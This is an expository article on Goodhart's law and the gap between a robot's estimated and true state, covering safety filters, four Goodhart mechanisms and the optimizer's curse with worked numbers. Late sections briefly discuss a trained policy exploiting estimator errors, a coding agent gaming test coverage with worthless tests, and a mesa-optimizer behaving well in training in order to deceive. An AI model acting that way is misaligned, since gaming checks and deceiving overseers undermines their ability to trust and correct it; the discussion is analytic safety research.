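# Goodhart's law and the gap between a system's estimated state and the true state

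## State estimates, safety guarantees and Goodhart's law

A robot, drone or self-driving car cannot observe its true state directly, so its software uses sensor readings to compute a state estimate, which is a best guess at where the machine is, how fast it is moving and what is in its way. Engineers write safety rules, and prove theorems about them, in terms of the true state, but the running machine applies those rules to the estimate. Keeping the estimate within safe limits therefore keeps the machine safe only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

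Goodhart's law is a maxim from monetary economics that a measure which tracks something well stops doing so once people use it to make decisions. An estimated safety margin can fail in this way when a planner, the software that searches for good routes or actions, uses it to choose among them. The more options the planner searches, the more chances it has to choose one that looks safe only because the estimate is wrong.

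### A robot that cannot stop in time

Suppose a delivery robot with a camera is moving down a corridor at 1.6 m/s toward a parked trolley. The numbers here are illustrative. To protect its cargo, the robot brakes at only 0.4 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, or 1.6² / (2 × 0.4) = 3.2 m. The trolley is 3.0 m away, but the camera software estimates the distance as 3.6 m.

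| Term | Definition | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| True state, x | the facts about the world that decide whether the system is safe | 3.0 m to the trolley |
| State estimate, x̂ | the system's computed belief about the true state, made from sensor readings | 3.6 m to the trolley |
| Estimation error, e | x̂ − x | +0.6 m |
| Safety function, h | a number computed from a state, zero or more when that state is safe | distance minus 3.2 m |
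| True margin, h(x) | how safe the system is | −0.2 m |
| Estimated margin, h(x̂) | how safe the system appears to itself | +0.4 m |
| Safety gap | h(x̂) − h(x) | +0.6 m |

A robot that has not yet hit anything is already unsafe if braking can no longer prevent a collision. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining a set of states as safe only if, from every state in it, some choice of controls keeps the system inside the set.

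A positive safety gap is dangerous because the system looks safer than it is, whereas a negative one makes the robot brake early and deliver late. Wang and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for errors in the safety function h, which can be wrong even when the state estimate is exact. In their simulated car race, one classical way of constructing h often labelled unsafe states safe, and 32 of 100 trials with it ended in a collision. Errors in h are a separate problem, so we assume from here on that h is correct and the error is in the state estimate.

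In the corridor, the gap and the error are both 0.6 m because h only subtracts a constant from the distance. Usually the two differ, because the gap depends on how much the error changes the value of h. If the robot also estimates its speed at 1.5 metres per second when the true speed is 1.6, it computes a stopping distance of about 2.8 m, and the gap widens from 0.6 m to nearly 1.0 m. An error about the trolley's colour doesn't change the gap.

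### What a safety filter guarantees

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor, which decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy, which can keep the system safe from its current state, and an intervention scheme, which overrides the proposed action when the monitor flags it. On the delivery robot, the planner proposes holding the current speed, the monitor evaluates h, and the fallback is to brake. Some filters use the planner's actions until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to the fallback. Others compute, at every cycle, the action closest to the planner's that still meets the safety condition. With an estimated margin of +0.4 m, either kind may let the robot keep moving.

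The same design is also used for systems whose state nobody can measure directly. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) builds a filter for generative AI from the same components, with a monitor that works from the AI system's internal state. Wang and colleagues also describe filters that operate inside a world model, a neural network's compressed internal description of a scene, to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of the container it carries. There, x̂ is a list of numbers inside a network, and even defining the error takes some work.

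Roughly, the theorem behind a filter is that if the system starts with h(x) ≥ 0 and the filter enforces its condition at the true state at every moment, then h(x) never drops below zero. If the filter runs on x̂ instead, the most it can directly guarantee is that h(x̂) never drops below zero, and even that requires an argument, because estimates jump when new readings arrive. As the robot in the corridor shows, h(x) can be negative while h(x̂) ≥ 0, and a more careful proof about h(x̂) would not rule this out.

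The missing premise is a bound on the error. Suppose that the size of e never exceeds some δ, and that h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. Then h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lδ, so a filter that keeps the estimated margin at Lδ or more keeps the true margin at zero or more. For the robot, with its speed known, L is 1 because each extra metre of distance adds a metre of margin. Suppose the camera software overstates the distance by a steady 0.6 m. If the engineers set δ = 0.6 m, the filter starts braking at an estimated 3.8 m, which is a true 3.2 m, and the robot stops just as it reaches the trolley. If they set δ = 0.3 m, the filter starts braking at a true 2.9 m, and the robot reaches the trolley when it still needs 0.3 m to stop. The inequality still follows from the assumed bound, but a bound of 0.3 m is false when the error is 0.6 m.

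Control theorists supply this premise in several ways. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shrinks the set of permitted estimates until any estimate inside it implies that the true state is in the original safe set. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a robustness term to the filter's condition. Their filter preserves the original safe set when errors are small, but when errors are larger it preserves only an enlarged set, which includes some states with h(x) below zero. An engineer can build that filter without knowing δ, but needs δ to work out which of the two guarantees the robot has. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among a filter's requirements, and justifying those bounds is the hard part.

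Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that most safety filters assume perfect state information. They tested what happens without it on a four-legged robot that had to cross a room with two obstacles. The robot navigated by its own odometry, which understated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the experimenters added a sideways bias of 15 cm. With a standard filter, the robot entered an obstacle's keep-out zone in 3 of 10 runs. With their own filter, which takes an error bound as an input, it had no collisions in 10 runs. The sample is small, and the experimenters had set the bound to cover both the drift and the bias they added, so the result is evidence that the filter works when its error bound holds, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find such a bound. In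 their simulations of a quadrotor drone with the standard filter, the drone crashed or broke another constraint in 0.1% of 1,000 runs at a low noise setting and in 17.7% when they tripled the noise.

The experimenters increased those errors themselves. Goodhart's law concerns the possibility that the search itself widens the gap between the estimated and true states, even when the camera and software stay the same.

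### Goodhart's sentence

Charles Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, wrote the paper behind the law for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia credits it with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper, calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". He writes that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

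Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the law with the example of wedding rings. Ring sales predict births a year or so later, and the correlation is real. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on how people behaved when nobody was using it to control births. Steele compares this with the economist Robert Lucas's critique, which allows forecasters to avoid the problem by including people's reactions to the policy in the model from the start.

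Goodhart's sentence does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed that there are at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed them further and noted that its categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G(s), where s is the state of a system, but can only compute a metric M(s). The regulator picks a threshold c and permits states with M(s) ≥ c. Garrabrant earlier called the goal V and the proxy U. A safety filter that permits states with h(x̂) ≥ 0 has the same form, where G is the true margin, M is the estimated margin, c is zero, and the safety gap is M − G. This application extends their scheme, which they wrote with public policy, machine learning and AI alignment in mind.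 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper*, illustrates all four Goodhart mechanisms with height and basketball skill.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for favourable noise. The model is M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the true goal and the noise is normally distributed. A state with a high M probably has a high G, but its noise is probably also positive, so G falls predictably short of M among the selected states. In MIRI's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is 6′3″. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable wherever the metric is inexact. Garrabrant also calls it by far the most benign of the four types of Goodhart effect, because if nothing else is going on, the option with the highest M is still the best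 bet, even though its M tends to overstate its G.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system to where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Nobody could have predicted that from a sample of ordinary tall people. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways the relation can fail. In the first, a model fitted to a narrow range of cases is too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve, and selection pushes the system to where the line no longer matches the curve. In the second, the relation is different beyond some boundary. This may be because the measurement goes wrong there, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, or because the process itself changes. For example, wind speed depends on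 height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground, than above it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. Good basketball players tend to be tall, so someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball, but practice does not increase height. The regulator can break the correlation between goal and metric by acting on a cause they share, by acting on a variable between them, or by setting the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that none of this requires uncertainty or misunderstanding. Even if a developer has an accurate model of wind speeds, building enough windmills in one place will change the wind that the model described.

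In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version that involves no lying. Suppose the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some noise X, which is as often negative as positive. A second agent knows this and acts first, favouring states in which its own goal multiplied by X is large. Over all states, a large product doesn't indicate that the agent's goal is well met, because X may be negative. But the regulator then selects states with a high metric, which are mostly states where X is high, and among those a large product does mean that the agent gets much of what it wanted.

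The labels need clear definitions because other writers use them differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, and extremal Goodhart as the point past which more optimization makes the true outcome worse. In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model, M equals G plus the same noise throughout, so nothing degrades and selection alone produces the shortfall. Manheim and Garrabrant also define extremal Goodhart by its cause, whereas the 2026 paper defines it by a result that several causes could produce. Definitions by cause are more useful here because the aim is to match a gap with a protection.

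### Selecting and intervening

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, in which a process searches states that exist or might exist and keeps those that score well. Causal effects require an intervention that alters the system. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the effect disappears when one samples a world in which the proxy happens to be high, instead of making it high. For example, choosing among finished algorithms by their scores on test inputs is selection, because the choice does not alter how any of them performs.

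If a regulator overlooks a shared cause but only selects, without intervening, Manheim and Garrabrant class the resulting error as regressional or extremal rather than causal, even though the regulator misunderstood the causes.

A planner is selecting when it ranks fifty routes by estimated margin, all computed from one camera image. Driving one of those routes is an intervention, because the robot's movement changes where the camera points and what the next image contains. Real robots do both several times a second, so the two are easy to confuse.

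### Turning up the pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard a planner, policy or selection process searches for options that score well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, raising the threshold c increases this pressure. On a robot, it comes from settings that an engineer can adjust, and these do not all act in the same way.

The simplest way to optimise harder is to score more candidate plans. Suppose one route in a hundred gets an estimate at least half a metre too generous, independently of the others. A planner that scores ten routes has about a 10% chance of having such a route among them. With a hundred routes the chance is 63%, and with a thousand it is close to certainty. Garrabrant describes an abstract example in which goal and metric are correlated but all possible points lie inside a large ball. A search draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest metric. As the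 number of draws increases, the chosen point at first gets better on both goal and metric. With enough draws, the boundary of the ball determines the choice instead of the correlation, and the chosen point lies at the very edge in the direction of the metric, where the goal is back to its average value.

The weight a planner gives to reaching the goal quickly also affects how much harm an estimation error can do. A planner that gives speed little weight may keep two metres clear of everything, and then an error of 0.6 m does no harm. If speed has a heavy weight, the winning route will often only just pass the filter, with an estimated margin near zero. Even a small positive safety gap then makes the true margin negative. The camera's errors are no larger than before, but the planner no longer leaves enough room to absorb them.

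For a policy that learns by trial and error, optimization pressure grows with the number of training steps. If the policy's reward depends on x̂, each further step can reinforce behaviour that exploits the estimator's errors. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues, who fitted scaling laws to how true reward diverges from proxy reward as optimization pressure grows. It also treats pressure as separate from the evaluation signal, so two systems with the same evaluator can be under different amounts of pressure. Similarly, two robots with identical cameras can face very different risks if one searches more extensively than the other.

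A system often moves away from its calibration data without anyone intending it. The calibrated region is the set of states and conditions in which engineers measured or bounded the estimator's error. For the delivery robot, this might be distances of one to five metres in daylight. A planner that considers more routes or gives more weight to speed may take the robot outside this region. A manager who sends the robot into a glass-walled lobby at night also takes it outside the region, without any change to the planner.

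The true margin equals the estimated margin minus the safety gap, so the true margin can grow even when the gap does. If harder search adds 0.5 m to the estimated margin and 0.2 m to the gap, the true margin grows by 0.3 m, though the robot is less safe than it appears. If the planner optimizes for speed and the estimated margin stays near zero, any growth in the gap reduces the true margin by about the same amount.

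Some theorists expect strong optimization to end badly in general. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that proxy and intention plausibly become negatively correlated by default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove for a model with a fixed, outcome-based objective that simple or random behaviour is safe and extreme competence brings catastrophe, while capabilities constrained by the right amount yield valuable outcomes. Both papers are about objectives that fail to capture what people want, whereas the error in a camera's distance estimate can be much more limited. If that error can never exceed 0.6 m and the robot's speed is known, the safety gap can never exceed 0.6 m either, however many routes the planner scores. Stronger optimization may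 therefore leave the safety gap bounded, widen it slowly, or widen it until true safety falls, depending on the particular gap and on how the optimization is strengthened.

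## Sorting an estimation gap by its mechanism

Whether a safety gap stays bounded or keeps widening depends largely on where the error comes from. Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms are a way of sorting errors by origin, and their wind gauge example is a case of state estimation, with the wind speed as the true state and the reading as the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crane must stop work at 20 m/s and has a gauge built for winds up to 15 m/s. In a wind of 21 m/s the gauge might read 18, so the crane looks safe when it is not. Manheim and Garrabrant write such a case as a goal that equals the metric plus one offset up to some boundary and plus a different offset beyond it. The crew can't learn the offset for a gale from readings taken in light winds, however many they take.

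The table extends all four mechanisms to state estimates.

| Mechanism | Proxy | Goal | Where the error comes from | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | estimated margin of the best-scoring plan | true margin of that plan | random noise, which the search favours when it is generous | the planner picks, out of 200 routes, one whose clearance the software overstated |
| Extremal | estimated margin outside the calibrated region | true margin there | the estimate relates to the world differently there | at a glass wall, the software computes the distance to a chair behind it |
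| Causal | estimated margin after the robot acts | true margin after the same action | the action changes the reading without changing the hazard to match | braking tips the camera down, and the trolley appears farther away |
| Adversarial | estimated margin, which another agent can influence | true margin, which that agent does not care about | the other agent's choice | a worker tapes a trolley so that robots keep moving |

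Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a category similar to the causal row. They sort the ways an AI system's objective can go wrong, and they classify a system's tampering with its observation function, the process that turns the true state into the system's observations, as causal Goodhart. In their diagram, the proxy depends on both the true objective and a third variable, which the system can change without affecting the true objective. For the braking robot, that variable is the camera's tilt.

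### Three questions

An engineer who finds that a robot was less safe than it appeared can sort the gap by asking these questions in order:

1. Does another agent choose the error? If so, the gap is adversarial.
2. Does the gap vanish when engineers only sample states with the same estimate, and do not bring them about? If so, it is causal.
3. Does the error's distribution depend on where the system is? If so, it is extremal.

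If every answer is no, the only explanation left is selection on noise, and the gap is regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together, so the remaining questions are worth asking even after a yes.

The question about other agents comes first because error data alone cannot answer it. Mateusz warns in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, that precautions against random noise will probably fail if an adversary selects the noise. Errors that an adversary picks can look random in a log, and a log that ends before the adversary starts won't contain them. The engineer has to ask who gains from the robot's mistakes and who can reach the things in front of its camera.

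The sampling question is Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart. To run it on the delivery robot, technicians could push the robot to many positions with its motors off, keep the images for which the software computes 3.6 m, and measure the true distances. They would then do the same for readings of 3.6 m taken while the robot drives itself. If the true distance averages 3.6 m for the pushed robot and 3.2 m for the driven one, something the robot does produces the gap. Both sets of images must come from the same places in the same light, or the technicians could mistake an effect of location or lighting for an effect of driving.

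A high correlation between estimated and true distance cannot replace this test. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, makes the general point that such a correlation does not show whether improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimization pressure increases.

To find out whether the error depends on location, engineers need an independent measurement, such as one from a laser rangefinder, in each kind of place where the robot works. Location includes any condition that affects the estimate, such as the light or the surface of the obstacle. A long search doesn't show whether the error varies between locations, because a planner could score a thousand routes through the same well-lit corridor. Manheim (2019) observes in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* that a long search time may only reflect the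 domain or an inefficient search.

### Four incidents

The incidents in the table are invented, but nothing in them is exotic.

In a well-lit hall, the planner scores 200 routes past a row of shelves and chooses the one with the largest estimated clearance, 0.9 m. The true clearance is 0.6 m. Nobody gains from the error. When technicians push the robot around the hall and select the readings of 0.9 m, the true clearances are also about 0.3 m smaller, so the robot's driving is not the cause. Across all 200 routes, the errors average zero and have the same spread along the whole row. The remaining explanation is selection on noise, meaning that the planner chose a route whose error happened to be large and positive.

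At night, a robot approaches a glass wall 2 m away, and its software computes 5 m, the distance to a chair behind the glass. Technicians get the same reading when they push the robot to the same spot, so the robot's own actions did not cause the error. The error is about 3 m in almost every image here, whereas in the corridor it averages zero. The gap is extremal, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, because the software is now computing the distance to a different object.

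Another robot brakes in pulses as it nears a trolley, and hits it. Its camera sits half a metre above the floor, and the software calculates distance from the angle of the trolley's base below the horizon, assuming the camera is level. At a true distance of 3.2 m, that angle is about 8.9 degrees. Braking tips the front of the robot down by one degree, so the base appears higher in the image and the software computes 3.6 m. The estimated margin is then 0.4 m, so the filter releases the brakes. The front rises, the estimate drops and the filter brakes again. The gap disappears in images sampled from a pushed robot, where a computed 3.6 m corresponds on average to a true 3.6 m, so the gap is causal.

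In the last case, a warehouse worker is tired of robots stopping beside his trolley and blocking the aisle, and he finds that a strip of mirrored tape along the trolley's base makes them drive on. A pushed robot gives the same wrong reading, and the error occurs only near taped trolleys. Engineers who skipped the question about other agents would call this extremal and add pictures of taped trolleys to the calibration data. That would work only until the worker tried something else.

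### Whether selection on noise counts

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average all the way up to seven feet, selecting on height doesn't make it a worse measure than it already was. The post would reserve the name for failures that go beyond the error one should expect from an imperfect correlation, though it concedes that people may underestimate that error when the correlation is high. Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect gives the objection some support, because it requires that optimization make a statistical relationship collapse, and nothing collapses in their regressional model.

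Manheim referred the critic to the joint paper and his later posts, without directly contesting the point. A better answer is that noise alone can ruin a measure if very large errors are common enough. Maier and colleagues describe results in which selection stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, which roughly means that extreme goal values are more common than extreme errors. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, strong selection becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines these grades without assuming that goal and error are independent. Camera software that occasionally mistakes a reflection for three metres of open floor may have an error tail heavy enough to make strong selection harmful.

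The objection also matters less for safety than for basketball. A coach choosing the best available player needs only a ranking, but a safety filter compares the estimated margin with a threshold, so the estimate itself has to be accurate. Even if the route with the largest estimated margin is the safest of the 200, it can still be unsafe.

### Borders between the categories

The same critic had complained that the taxonomy defines adversarial Goodhart by the presence of agents but defines the other forms statistically, which makes it hard to show that the categories cover every case without overlapping. By the time of the post, the critic had accepted the mixed definitions, believing that no single formalism will fit Goodhart's law.

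Manheim and Garrabrant had already said that other agents produce Goodhart effects through the other mechanisms. Manheim's reply makes the stronger claim that every failure involving several agents could also happen with one, and that misaligned goals or poor coordination bring it about. He catalogues such cases, including spoofed and filtered inputs, in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). On this reading, "adversarial" identifies who is responsible for an error, and the other labels describe its form. The taped trolley is then both adversarial and extremal, and the engineers need both labels.

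The border between regressional and extremal is also blurred, and Krakovna and Kumar say they are unsure where it lies in their own scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant offer a partial criterion for cases where the regulator overlooked something that affects the metric. Suppose the shine of the floor also influences the camera software and the engineers never considered it. If the shine adds errors with the distribution they had assumed, it is only more noise, but if the distribution is different, their model is insufficient and the failure is extremal. So an error that varies with location is not extremal when the engineers have measured the variation and included it in their error model, as when they know that the camera's errors double between two metres and four.

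Mateusz instead sorts errors by whether a person is wrong about which variables affect which, the function that connects them, or the distribution of the random parts. He treats extremal Goodhart as a special case of a mistaken function, and says regressional Goodhart occurs when an intervention affects the measurement both directly and through the target. The braking robot fits that description of regressional Goodhart, but it is causal under Garrabrant's test. Under either scheme, the important fact for an engineer to record is that braking tips the camera by one degree.

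### A policy that finds the errors by itself

Suppose a delivery robot learns to drive by trial and error. It is rewarded for speed and penalised whenever its estimated margin falls below zero. After long training, it approaches trolleys at a slant, and from that angle the software overstates the distance by half a metre. The result looks like an attempt to deceive the engineers, although nobody intended to deceive them.

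An estimation gap can be exploited without an opponent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) distinguishes exploitation by outside adversaries from exploitation that arises in the optimizer itself, and studies the second kind in world models (learned predictions of how actions change the environment). It calls a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another under the model but below it in reality. The paper proves that if policies may change their behaviour over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies equally or exactly as they rank in reality. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies, and even a finite set does not guarantee safety.

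The theorem is about predictions of the future, but the camera's error is about the present. The theorem also shows only that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists. Training may never find that pair, and the reversal may be tiny. The same paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur, under a relaxed definition of exploitability.

There is also experimental evidence that a policy's behaviour affects an estimator's error. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) compared a policy rewarded only for a tracking task with one also rewarded for keeping an estimator's error small. The added reward reduced the error by 44.2%. The plotted mean error leaves out episodes in which the estimated position went outside the simulated area, so it may miss some of the worst failures. The result makes it harder to dismiss the possibility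 that rewarding a policy for a large estimated margin would increase the error, but it doesn't show that this would happen.

Manheim and Garrabrant's closest category is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this category, the regulator offers an incentive, and the agent adds the regulator's metric to its existing goal. A reward for a large estimated margin fits the incentive part well, but the rest fits badly because an untrained steering network has no existing goal.

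Calling the slanted approach a cobra effect would not identify the mechanism. In what the paper calls a normal cobra effect, the agent alters a cause the regulator overlooked. In a non-causal one, the agent's search produces extremal effects or worsens regressional ones. The engineer therefore still has to run the sampling test. If a robot that technicians place at the same slant gives the same wrong reading, the policy has found a region where the software is inaccurate, and the gap is extremal. The gap would be causal if the policy had learned to tip the camera by tapping the brakes.

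Extremal and causal Goodhart are easy to confuse. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* gives, as an example of extremal Goodhart, an AI coding agent that maximizes test coverage with tests that run every line but check none of the logic. Its example of causal Goodhart is a language model that writes passing tests without the development effort that usually accompanies them. In both cases, the system responds to an instruction about tests by writing worthless ones. Telling the two apart would require looking at code written without such an instruction, to see whether equally high coverage still went with correct code.

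A trained policy could become an adversary in the full sense if it acquired its own goal and chose errors to serve it. Krakovna and Kumar discuss this possibility as mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. They match one form of it to each Goodhart mechanism, and the adversarial form is a system that behaves well in training in order to deceive. There is little reason to suspect a small steering network of this, but if a policy is capable enough to model its engineers, the question about other agents has to cover the policy too.

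### When the label changes the remedy

The standard remedy for noise is a Bayesian correction, which combines each reading with what the engineers know about typical distances and errors. It can work very well even when the errors are large. Suppose the true distance varies by about a metre around a known average, and the reading is always wrong by exactly 10 m, upward or downward with equal probability. Software given these facts can nearly always determine the direction of the error and subtract it.

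Theorists of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, accept Bayesian correction as an answer to regressional Goodhart only if the true situation is among the possibilities the model allows for. If the software's model contains no glass walls, a Bayesian correction in the lobby returns a wrong distance with high confidence. The exact calculation also often requires too much computation.

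Extremal failure worries these theorists more because it can come with little warning. A robot with a weak planner may keep to the corridor for months, and no problem will appear in its logs. After an upgrade, the planner finds a short cut through the lobby, and the robot encounters the full 3 m error on its first night there. A sufficiently good probability model would cover this case in principle. However, the planner searches for routes that the same model rates highly, so it is likely to end up choosing routes affected by whatever the model leaves out.

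Averaging more images would therefore help in the hall with the shelves but not at the glass wall, where engineers have to calibrate the software for glass or keep the robot away. None of these measures would help the braking robot, which was in a familiar corridor at a familiar distance. Its engineers have to break the link between braking and the reading, for instance by adding a sensor that measures the camera's tilt. Krakovna and Kumar similarly describe the remedies for tampering as changes to the causal graph that remove the incentive. With the taped trolley, recalibration helps only until the worker responds, so the engineers might do better to add a sensor that tape doesn't affect, or to stop blocking his aisle.

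Sometimes a safeguard works regardless of which mechanism caused the gap. A margin based on an error bound is enough under all four mechanisms if the bound holds wherever the robot goes and whatever anyone does. Low speed and a padded bumper also limit the harm from an error, whatever caused it.

The distinction between causal and extremal gaps can also matter less. If the calibration data come from a robot that drives and brakes by itself, the engineers have measured the error during deceleration, and the software can correct for it as it would for dim light. For a trained policy, the correction may not last, because further training against the new software is a new search for its remaining errors.

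## Calculating what selection does to noisy estimates

In the hall with the shelves, the planner compared 200 routes and chose one that looked 0.3 m safer than it was. An engineer can predict the average gap from how much the routes' true margins vary, how large the estimation errors are, how those errors are distributed, and how many routes the planner compares. The error distribution also determines whether comparing more routes keeps leading to safer choices.

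### The best of N routes

Suppose the true margins of the available routes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ = 1 m. The software's error on each route is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 m. It is independent of the route's true margin and of the errors on other routes. The robot's numbers here are illustrative.

The two variances add, so the estimated margins have a variance of τ² + σ² = 1.25 and a spread of about 1.12 m. When a route's estimate is above average, part of that advantage is real and part is error. With normal distributions, the expected split follows the variances, so the error's share is

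σ² / (σ² + τ²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

and the other 80% is real. The planner looks only at the estimates. Once we know the winner's estimate, the fact that it won tells us nothing more about its error, so the 20% share is the same for the best of ten routes as for the best of a thousand.

Comparing more routes raises the winner's estimate. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.51 above, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Multiplying these figures by 1.12 m gives the winner's estimated advantage over an average route, which then splits 80 to 20.

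| Routes compared | Estimated advantage of the winner | True advantage | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 m | 1.38 m | 0.34 m |
| 100 | 2.80 m | 2.24 m | 0.56 m |
| 1,000 | 3.62 m | 2.90 m | 0.72 m |

The gap has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of log N. The planner would have to compare about two million routes to double the gap it gets with 100. The true advantage grows four times as fast as the gap, so a robot that takes the best of 1,000 routes is still safer than one that takes the best of ten.

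Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this calculation to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then among options whose measure exceeds a high threshold m, the goal averages about (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) times m. With c = 0 and the robot's numbers, the fraction is 0.8, as before. They call this case benign. As m increases, the correlation between measure and goal weakens among the selected routes because their estimates are nearly the same, but the average goal keeps rising.

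Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error, and the formula shows why. Suppose the true margins have a spread of 0.5 m, the errors have a spread of 1 m, and the software tends to overstate the margin where space is tight, so that c = −0.4. The fraction is then −0.15 / 0.45, or −1/3. Each extra metre of estimated margin goes with a third of a metre less true margin, even though all the distributions are normal.

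### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the winner's expected shortfall the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that assumes only that each option's estimate is right on average, so the curse does not depend on normal distributions.

Let W be the route with the robot's highest estimate and B the route that is truly safest. W's true margin is no higher than B's, so W's gap is at least W's estimate minus B's true margin. W's estimate is no lower than B's, so that difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true margin, which is B's error. The noise doesn't affect which route is B, so B's error averages zero. W's gap therefore averages zero or more.

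The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because the winner's whole advantage is then error. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent normal errors. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and by 1.54 with ten. If the robot had ten equally safe routes, its gap would be 0.77 m instead of 0.34 m, and searching would not have found it a safer route.

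The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a column of numbers that came from a faulty simulation. For three options whose true values are one error spread apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 error spreads, not 0.22 as the 2006 paper reported. When the values are two error spreads apart, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value by 0.21 error spreads on average, four times the original figure.

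### Why a filter is different from a score

Suppose the safety filter requires an estimated margin of at least 0.5 m, and the planner prefers any shortcut that passes the filter over the long way round. A shortcut with a true margin of −0.5 m passes only if the estimate is at least 1.0 m too high. That is an error of two standard deviations or more, which happens 2.3% of the time.

If there are N such shortcuts and the software misjudges each one independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.023)^N, or 21% for ten shortcuts, 50% for thirty and 90% for a hundred. The planner takes whichever one passes, so these are also the probabilities that the robot drives somewhere it cannot stop in time. When the planner ranked routes by estimated margin, a wider search found better routes as well as larger overestimates of the margin, but here the shortcuts are all equally bad,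 so a wider search can find only larger overestimates.

The 90% figure depends on every shortcut being unsafe. If one in ten instead has a true margin of +0.5 m, each of those passes half the time. A planner that picks at random among the shortcuts that pass then picks an unsafe one about 29% of the time, however many it considers. A planner that picks the fastest may do worse, since the fastest shortcut is often the tightest.

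Engineers can compensate with a larger buffer. To hold the overall probability at 2.3%, they need a buffer of 0.92 m for ten unsafe shortcuts, 1.25 m for a hundred and 1.54 m for a thousand. The required buffer grows slowly for the same reason the gap does. However, a larger buffer also rejects more good routes. A shortcut with a true margin of 1 m fails a 0.5 m buffer 16% of the time and a 1.25 m buffer 69% of the time.

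### Shared errors and fresh ones

The shortcuts may not be independent. If they all squeeze past the same trolley, and the software makes one estimate of how far the trolley sticks out, they pass or fail together. The probability then stays at 2.3% for any number of shortcuts.

Smith and Winkler made the same point with an example of two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate is too high is 75%, so the selected option is usually overrated. If the two errors are always the same, the chance is 50%, and the selected option's estimate is right on average.

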